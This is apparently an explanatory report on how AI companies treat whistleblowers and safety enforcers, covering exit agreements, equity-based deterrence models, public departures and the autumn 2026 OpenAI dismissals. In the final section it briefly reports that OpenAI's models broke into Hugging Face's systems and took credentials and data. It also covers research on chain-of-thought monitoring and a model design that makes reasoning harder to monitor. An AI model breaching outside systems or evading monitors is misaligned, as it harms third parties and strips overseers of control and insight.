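Many research-integrity officers, who handle misconduct allegations at universities, hold senior positions. Greene and colleagues interviewed 102 of the 141 officers they approached. More than a third were vice presidents, and 58% had only one person between them and top management. Yet *Ten Simple Rules for Protecting Research Integrity* says that such officers "often wield very little power", so rank alone does not determine how much an enforcer can do.

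In the same interviews, 92% of the officers felt obliged to file an allegation themselves if they had credible evidence of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An officer who files such a duty report needs protection as much as the scientists she advises. But the interviews covered what officers told whistleblowers, not what happened to the officers themselves. About 68% said they discussed protection from retaliation at the first meeting, while only 25% said they discussed the experience of retaliation.

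### Why known cases mislead

Samples of known whistleblowers can overstate the harm because punishment often makes a case known. An employee who raises a concern and gets a polite answer has no reason to sue or call a journalist. Suppose that 900 employees raise concerns quietly and their companies punish 5% of them, while another 100 go public and their companies punish 60%. A researcher who finds only the public cases would report a rate of 60%, but the rate for all 1,000 employees is 10.5%.

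The same samples can understate the harm because they leave out people who stayed silent. Suppose another 200 employees said nothing because they worked for vindictive managers, who would have punished 80% of them. If they had spoken, the overall rate of punishment would have been 22%. Dyck and colleagues make a similar point about their own figures, which come from employees who weighed the likely consequences and reported anyway. The samples also miss people who sign a secret settlement and people who suffer only a lost promotion that nobody can trace to their report.

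The bias works differently for enforcers, who seldom choose whether to raise a concern because doing so is their job. Most of their objections are routine, so the few enforcers who become publicly known are even less typical of their profession than other whistleblowers are of theirs. A survey of working compliance officers has the opposite problem, because it misses people whom retaliation drove out of compliance work.

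### How shares raise the stakes

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn gradually over several years. Shares they have already earned are "vested". If a company grants an employee $4 million of shares over four years and dismisses her after one, she keeps $1 million and loses $3 million. If the share price has tripled by then, she loses $9 million. Dismissal alone causes this loss, without the company taking back any vested shares.

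An employee's vested shares are safer than her unvested ones, but less so if she cannot sell them. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits. Until then, the company has some power over their savings. A stock-market listing like the one Anthropic has planned would reduce that power, because employees could eventually sell vested shares to anyone. They would still lose their unvested shares if they left.

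These sums are far larger than those in the older studies. Dey and colleagues estimated a loss of $6,500 a year, and at that rate a whistleblower would take about 300 years to lose $2 million. Wealth can also protect employees, since an engineer who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to be dismissed. Employees are most exposed to pressure when nearly all their wealth is in unsold shares and they have little cash.

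### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mostly doing forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 after coming to believe that the company was putting speed of development ahead of safety. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes what happened next.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars. Such terms appear to go back to 2017.

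Kokotajlo refused. In an online comment on 11 May, he confirmed that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him.

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation into the agreements. Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about them and approved them.

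OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not a person had signed an exit agreement. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing clauses, except mutual ones.

By OpenAI's account, nobody lost any shares, but a threat can deter people even if it is never carried out. Over 500 people may have signed, according to an online post that AIWI cites, and the secrecy clause barred them from warning others who were about to sign. Outsiders learned of the terms because one person refused them. By April 2026, only five former employees had publicly confirmed their release, though others may have seen no need to announce theirs.

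The agreements made it financially costly to raise objections later, including for former enforcers who knew how OpenAI had applied its safety policy. They were not retaliation, because OpenAI used them even for people who had never objected to anything.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to accept anonymous reports, and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. Six signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring.

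In July, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators about serious risks. Five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the penalties. The commission has not announced any action on the complaint.

The later careers of the seven named signatories are some evidence against blacklisting. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. But they are sought-after technical researchers, and Anthropic was an obvious place for critics of OpenAI to go. A product-policy manager with the same reputation for objecting might get fewer job offers.

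### Exit terms now

OpenAI no longer includes the non-disparagement clause in its standard exit agreements. It published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI's main reservations are that the protections may not be legally binding and that the people who handle reports may not be independent enough of executives and company lawyers.

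Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Anthropic has also said that neither confidentiality nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent whistleblowing about safety.

Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for that statement in the January 2026 AI Safety Index, a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection. Their employees cannot check in advance whether they would be protected, though a zero does not prove that a company silences former staff.

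A company's promises about its standard agreements don't rule out individual ones. A company that dismisses someone who enforced its safety rules may offer her extra pay to stay silent. If she accepts, the public is unlikely to learn the terms, which may or may not be legally enforceable.

### How a small risk can silence someone

A modest chance of losing her shares may be enough to keep an employee quiet even when she thinks she is probably right. Say she believes a planned launch is dangerous and is 70% sure. If she is right, speaking up has a 20% chance of changing the decision. She would give $500,000 of her own money to prevent the harm, and she expects the argument to cost her the equivalent of $20,000 in time and stress. She holds $2 million in unsold equity, and *r* is the chance that speaking up costs her all of it. Her expected net gain from speaking is

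0.7 × 0.2 × $500,000 − $20,000 − *r* × $2,000,000.

With no risk to her equity, she gains $50,000 by speaking, so she speaks. A 5% risk of losing it adds an expected loss of $100,000, which would leave her $50,000 worse off, so she stays silent. Even if she became certain that the launch is dangerous, she would stay silent, because speaking would still leave her $20,000 worse off.

She breaks even at a risk of 2.5%, or one chance in 40. The more equity she has, the smaller the risk that silences her:

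| Unsold equity | Risk of losing it at which she stops speaking |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 25% |
| $2 million | 2.5% |
| $10 million | 0.5% |

The example probably understates the deterrent, because in it every dollar lost does equal harm. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, if the $2 million is 85% of what she owns, as it was for Kokotajlo's family, a 5% risk of losing it is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $213,000, more than twice the expected loss of $100,000.

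Her silence can be reasonable for her and still very harmful to everyone else. If the launch would do $100 million of damage to the public, speaking up would prevent $14 million of it on average. But she bears all the risk of speaking up, and she weighs it against only the part of that benefit she personally cares about.

Keeping quiet also carries a risk for an internal enforcer, because the company might later blame her for missing the problem. If that gives her a 3% chance of losing the same equity, speaking up adds only two percentage points to her risk, and she goes ahead. But she has to make this decision repeatedly, and ten objections that each carry a 5% risk together carry a 40% chance of losing the equity.

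### How one dismissal silences others

The chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they saw or heard about someone else's punishment. The punishment changes their estimate of *r*, because employees rarely know how their company treats people who object and so learn from the few cases they hear about.

Suppose the employee with $2 million in equity thinks there is a 90% chance that her company is tolerant and takes equity from only 1% of objectors, and a 10% chance that it is vindictive and takes it from 11%. Her overall estimate of the risk is 2%, just below her limit, so she would speak. Then she learns that the company has punished a colleague for objecting. A vindictive company is 11 times as likely to do that, so she now thinks there is a 55% chance that hers is vindictive. Her estimate of her own risk rises to 6.5%, and she keeps quiet.

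The colleague's dismissal can deter the employee even if it isn't a clear case of retaliation. Suppose 3% of objectors also lose their jobs and equity for unrelated reasons, in either sort of company. If the employee hears only that an objector is gone, she puts the chance of a vindictive company at 28% and her own risk at 3.8%, which is still above her limit. A justified dismissal can therefore frighten staff, so the company has a reason to explain it to them as far as privacy allows.

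OpenAI says Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal was unrelated to objections she had raised. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and "that is its own message to everyone still inside the company".

Retaliation deters employees much faster than its absence reassures them. In the same example, seeing one colleague object and go unpunished would have lowered the employee's original estimate only from 2% to 1.9%, because most objectors go unpunished even at a vindictive company. After one clear case of retaliation, she would need to see 19 objectors go unpunished before she was willing to speak again.

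Surveys confirm that fear keeps many people quiet, though they seldom show whether that fear came from seeing someone punished. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) found that half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it, compared with 28% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey. Among people who would not report, 59% cite fear of retaliation, according to a figure quoted by the law firm Outten & Golden. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* describes a doctoral student who did nothing about her supervisor because "there is no going against my boss". She had heard of earlier lawsuits in which, she said, the university had always protected the supervisor. Her case is close to a pure chilling effect because other people's experience stopped her.

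Nearly half of the compliance professionals in the 2026 survey said that fear of retaliation had stopped them from speaking up at some point in their careers. Their silence may do more harm than an ordinary employee's, because colleagues who notice the same problem may assume that compliance staff have already raised it.

Some insiders now avoid the risk by going to journalists anonymously. AIWI counted sixteen such cases at AI companies and other large technology firms in the year to February 2026. According to one of these accounts, OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and documents to work out who could have leaked to the press. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. Anonymity offers little protection to an enforcer who objects through the proper channels, because everyone knows whose job it was to write the report.

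## What public departures from AI companies show

Outsiders have judged how AI companies treat safety staff largely by who left and what they said about it, because departures are often public and employees who stay silent out of fear leave no public trace.

These departures fall into four kinds. In the first, the company dismisses an employee, who alleges that it was retaliating for an objection she had made. In the second, an employee resigns in protest and criticises the company publicly. In the third, the company reassigns the head of a safety team or dissolves the team, which removes people from enforcement roles without dismissing anyone. The fourth is an ordinary departure, such as leaving for a more interesting job.

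### Dismissals that employees blame on their objections

The earliest well-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics research team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 the two of them and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying and criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal mailing list. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

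Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and the authors had submitted it too late for a proper review. Google also told Gebru that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. So the two sides largely agree that her protest ended her job, which is unusual in these disputes. They disagree about whether she had effectively resigned and whether the way she protested justified Google's response.

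Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports at the time said she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Even if Google's description is accurate, it does not show whether Google would have fired someone who copied the same material for a purpose it did not object to.

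Gebru and Mitchell studied the harms of AI, and their jobs did not involve applying safety policy. In the dispute over the paper, it was Google that applied a rule, which required staff to submit papers for review. Google's chief executive later apologised for the distrust that Gebru's departure had caused, and the company promised new procedures for sensitive exits. Gebru founded a research institute and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute still noted several prominent dismissals at Google in a late-2025 record of how AI companies treat whistleblowers. Google had often presented these dismissals as disputes about security or scholarship.

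Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 is closer to a safety dispute. He worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview that June.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against spies, especially Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and the human resources department officially warned him for this. The company later searched his communications and dismissed him, mainly for leaking. The leak was a document of safety ideas he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. By his account, the only confidential information OpenAI could point to was a line about planning for human-level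 AI in 2027 or 2028, a timetable the team had already made public. OpenAI also said he had been unforthcoming during its investigation, because he could not remember who he had sent the document to.

The detail that would matter most in court is Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not written the security memo. That would make the memo a but-for cause of his dismissal even if the leak was real. Employers rarely admit this, and Aschenbrenner's word is the only public evidence that OpenAI did. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

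OpenAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to receive his first shares, worth nearly $1 million. It offered him the shares if he signed its exit agreement, and he refused. The timing gave OpenAI leverage, but it does not prove that OpenAI chose the date for that reason.

Aschenbrenner also says there was pressure to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return. He agreed that the board should resign but did not sign, partly because the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. His account of the letter is first-hand, but he has a grievance. Security was not part of his job, so he was a whistleblower to the board rather than an enforcer. He has since founded an investment fund. OpenAI has published a policy that forbids retaliation for raising concerns.

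### The lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2024 as one of its first employees, and was promoted to a senior post within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He alleges that he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety would lead it to break the law, for example by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim also alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he asked for and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. He says he lost shares as a result (summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After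 Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*).

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit. The company, by then known as SpaceXAI, missed a New York City Council hearing on AI safety in early October 2026, and the council used a subpoena to bring it to another on 16 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that its witness, the government-affairs manager Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the witness was lying, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports.

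A government-affairs manager may well not know that one engineer was dismissed a year earlier, but it is more surprising that she had not heard of a lawsuit the press had covered in June. She did not deny Kim's allegations or give another reason for his dismissal, so the public record contains Kim's account but not the company's. As of late 2026, there was no reported ruling in the lawsuit.

If the dates in the complaint are correct, the timing is stronger evidence of retaliation than it would be for a reviewer who objects every month, because a presentation to the company's leaders is a single event that a supervisor might want to prevent. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives the same sequence as Claims Journal, but both reports rely on the complaint, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. xAI could respond by showing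 that Ba decided to dismiss Kim before anyone scheduled the presentation, or that Ba had documented problems with Kim's work.

Kim also claims in his suit that Musk expected xAI to put proper safety testing in place and that Ba ignored him. If so, Ba had in effect exempted himself from the chief executive's instructions, and Kim was trying to apply them to Ba's project. Kim told the council that he built systems used to train Grok, and that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. The press accounts don't make clear whether applying safety rules was part of his job or something he took on himself.

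Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that announced his appointment a week before he sued. At least one employer evidently did not mind his reputation for objecting, but that employer's purpose is to reduce the risks of AI.

### Resignations in protest

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do, and OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

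Part of the dispute was about computing power. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites, the team never got the promised amount. Aschenbrenner says the promise had been important in recruiting people and OpenAI broke it.

The wording could mean either a fifth of OpenAI's computers at any time or a fixed quantity, a fifth of the 2023 total. Spread evenly over four years, the fixed quantity would come to only 5% of the 2023 total per year, which would be a shrinking share of what OpenAI had as it bought more chips. On that reading, a team that received little in its first ten months might not have been far behind schedule. But OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years of the promise left, so the team could never have received the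 rest.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld computing power because the team had objected to something, and a company with too few chips has an obvious commercial reason to use them for its products. Sutskever and Leike led the same team and faced the same shortage of computing power, but they gave very different impressions of the company when they left in the same week. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike went on to do similar research at Anthropic.

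Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, where he was senior adviser on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He left partly because the company limited what he could publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

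Brundage protested mildly, and his departure was close to an ordinary one. Companies can limit publishing to silence critics, but they also do so to protect trade secrets. Brundage later founded an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

Anthropic also had resignations in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, published a farewell letter saying he had found it hard to let values govern actions, both at work and in society. He did not describe any broken rule or punishment.

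Jacob Coxon drew far more attention when he announced in September that he was leaving because, he said, Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. More than 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately commented, but Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), so his job was to build models rather than check them.

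On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that AI companies still followed the start-up habit of moving fast and fixing things later, and that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture at the companies. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that they were focused on safety and open to some of its proposals.

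In the coverage of his resignation and testimony, Coxon does not claim that Anthropic punished him or anyone else. His complaint is about the direction of the whole industry. Within days of his resignation, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI development should slow down. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his posts. That suggests they did not expect to lose their jobs for it, although agreeing with a popular post is less risky than blocking a colleague's launch.

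### Changes at the top of OpenAI's Preparedness team

The people whose work was closest to enforcement left their posts much more quietly. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role about eight months later. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that, after many years as a manager, he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare.

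OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela had helped prepare the new version of its safety framework and was now working on things that excited him. The company said it had divided the preparedness work among several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. A former senior employee was more worried about the earlier change, and told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who "was empowered at all".

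The Information reported that OpenAI moved Mądry a few days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety. That timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because the concerns came from the senators. Obsolete does not report that either man had objected to anything or complained of his treatment. A company can tactfully get rid of an enforcer by moving them to attractive work elsewhere, but good employers also make such moves for talented people who want a change.

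Frequent changes in safety leadership can weaken enforcement, whatever the reasons for them, because each new head must learn the work and build authority with the product teams. OpenAI named five staff members to its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and only two were still in the same or similar roles by April 2025. OpenAI disputes a later report that it has disbanded its Preparedness team.

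### Few of the people who left were enforcers

| Person | Kind of departure | Was enforcement part of the job? | Publicly alleged retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Dismissal, or resignation by Google's account | No | Yes |
| Mitchell | Dismissal | No | Implied |
| Aschenbrenner | Dismissal | No | Yes |
| Kim | Dismissal | Unclear | Yes |
| Leike | Protest, and his team dissolved | No | No |
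| Brundage | Mild protest, and his team dissolved | No | No |
| Sharma | Mild protest | Unclear | No |
| Coxon | Protest | No | No |
| Mądry | Reassignment | Yes | No |
| Candela | Reassignment | Yes | No |

Only two people in the table had jobs that clearly included enforcement, and they are also the only two who changed posts without public complaint. The table leaves out Ryan Beiermeister, an enforcer whom OpenAI dismissed for alleged misconduct, which she denies, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Most of the best-known departures are still evidence about how AI companies treat researchers and critics rather than enforcers.

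People who enforce safety rules may be treated better than critics, perhaps because the company has asked them to object. They may also have more reason to stay silent. A reviewer knows about unreleased models and confidential test results, so she can say less about a dispute without breaking her confidentiality agreement, whereas a researcher can criticise the company's general direction without revealing anything confidential.

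### Whether half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he counted about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety, of whom about 16 remained, so about 14 had left, or about 47%.

The count was one former employee's estimate, and it covered people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, not everyone who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. If another 30 people did that product work and four of them had left, the rate for all 60 would have been 30%. In a group as small as Kokotajlo's, a few doubtful cases can also change the rate. The loss would be 39% if 17 of 28 people remained, and 53% if 15 of 32 did.

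OpenAI replied with much the same statement it had made about the *Right to Warn* letter in June and did not offer a different count. Neither side gave OpenAI's normal turnover rate, which is needed to judge how unusual the losses were. The next table uses several possible rates, assuming that the 14 people left over about eight months.

| Normal turnover per year | Expected departures among 30 people in eight months | Departures beyond that |
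|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 12 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | 9 | 5 |
| 61% | 14 | 0 |

Normal turnover would have to be about 61% a year to account for all the departures, which is implausibly high for a company whose staff own valuable shares. So something probably drove safety researchers away in 2024. But they did not leave independently. When a team loses its leaders and the company dissolves it, several members may leave for the same reason, which need not be retaliation.

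Kokotajlo said that the exits were uncoordinated and that he could not speak for everyone, but he thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He also described people who focused on AGI safety as increasingly marginalised, and said there was a chilling effect on publishing research about risks. Marginalisation and a chilling effect are closer to retaliation than giving up is, but he did not say how many of the 14 who left had experienced either.

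At least one person on Goldman's list of departures gave a different reason. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to do more hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for safety research at OpenAI was not why he left. He may have been polite about a company he had helped to found. But if his account is accurate, he left for ordinary reasons, and the 47% includes his departure as well as Leike's.

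### Companies with no public cases

Most of the known cases are at OpenAI, while the public knows almost nothing about some other companies. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, leaks or disputes over confidentiality agreements at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also found no newly reported incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic between summer and late 2025.

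Silence can mean that a company treats objectors well or that it has frightened them, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Suppose a well-run company has a 2% chance each year of a public case, a company that retaliates openly has a 40% chance, and a company that retaliates but keeps its victims quiet has a 5% chance. If an outsider starts out thinking the three equally likely, a year with no cases lowers the probability of open retaliation from 33% to 24%. The probability that the company is well run is then 39%, and the probability that it has silenced people is 38%. After five years with no cases, the probability of open retaliation is down to 4%, but the other two are still close, at 51% and 44%.

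Kim's case shows how misleading a quiet period can be. The institute's entry for xAI in late 2025 describes a leak about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces. xAI had dismissed Kim that September, but the entry does not mention him because he did not sue until nine months later.

Disputes at other companies show some of the reasons employees stay silent. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir about the company, now called Meta. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order barring her from disparaging it. Meta says she signed the underlying agreement voluntarily. At Alibaba in 2021, an employee accused her manager of sexual assault after her internal complaints had failed. The company fired the manager, but it later dismissed the employee for "spreading false information".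 It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. Neither dispute concerned AI safety, but an employee considering reporting a skipped test would probably take note of them.

There is even less evidence about DeepSeek and Z.ai. Foreign journalists have few sources inside Chinese companies, so they would probably have nothing to report whether or not these companies punish people. The absence of reports should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of them.

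### Why a count of departures can mislead

Companies that treat departing staff better may end up with worse reputations. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, which made it easier for them to criticise the company in public. A competitor that enforced such clauses would have had fewer public critics, and would look like the better employer if the companies were compared by their number of critics.

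Public hearings are a sensible way to find out what can go wrong inside an AI company but, as with other samples of known whistleblowers, a poor way to find out how often it does. Coxon, for example, appeared before the New York council at the request of Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

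Counting departures can even make a company that doesn't retaliate look worse than one that does. Suppose two companies each have 30 safety staff. The first punishes nobody, but 12 of its staff resign because they think it is building AI too quickly. The second punishes 12 people who objected by excluding them from meetings or taking away their staff or bonuses. Only three of them leave, because the others are waiting for their shares to vest.

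It would be more useful to follow everyone who blocked a launch or reported a violation in a given year than to count departures. A study could compare their pay, duties and promotions two years later with those of matched colleagues. AI companies have the records needed, and an outside assessor could do the study without naming anyone.

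## Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in autumn 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the three were allowed to do what they did. Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked to outside safety groups, and Wang accepts that she opened an executive's email. All three deny breaking any rules and say OpenAI's stated reasons are not the real ones.

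### Their jobs

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A model is "monitorable" if people or other AI systems can detect misbehaviour by reading it. Before joining OpenAI, the three started a position paper by researchers from several companies on why this monitoring was useful and how easily the industry could lose it.

Korbak previously worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he helped write the company's safety strategy and looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra and related models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a lab that studies misaligned AI. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable.

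Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Korbak and colleagues write that she coined the term "pacing", later used in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

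### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. METR is a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

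METR published a detailed report in late August. The investigators called their work "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR also left open whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed this out in a letter to OpenAI before the dismissals. He complained that the company had not told him what became of the credentials and data its models took.

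On 12 September, Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. At the end of the month, two days before the dismissals, the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits AI developers to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

### The search for a leak

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to find out who had talked to the press. On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra's design, which reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report.

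By that account, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin reports that the team found the researchers' chats with Greenblatt set to delete messages automatically after a certain time. The Free Press Journal attributes such chats to only some of the three.

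Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because some people use them for every conversation. Suppose OpenAI initially thought there was a 20% chance that a particular employee had leaked the design. If 90% of leakers use disappearing messages but 60% of innocent safety researchers do too, finding them should raise that chance only to 27%. Once the messages are gone, they also cannot show that an employee is innocent. If OpenAI had a written rule against discussing work this way, an employee could have broken it without revealing anything secret.

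A few weeks earlier, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. After such an arrest, a company might search employees' phones for security reasons even if it had no dispute with its safety staff.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the newspaper's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The newspaper did not name the researchers at first, but later did so, citing anonymous sources. The three say they did not give the story to the media.

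### What each of them says

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Each also posted a separate account online.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he was given was the way he communicated with METR, and that he received no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that he made every effort to follow them.

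Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. His work on commitments between companies required a lot of outside contact, and he says board members and top executives knew about it. He also says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

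Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

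All three deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say damaged their efforts to limit hard-to-monitor designs. They also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a board-level memo being shared, and say the company never raised it with them. In the letter, they do not discuss Signal or the phone checks. If Korbak is right that OpenAI gave him no other reason, the company either counted the Signal chats as part of how he communicated or did not tell him they mattered.

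### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has consistently said that the three broke rules about information. Its first statement cited its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Wang's account fits the word "accessing" better than it fits the early reports of a leak to an outside group.

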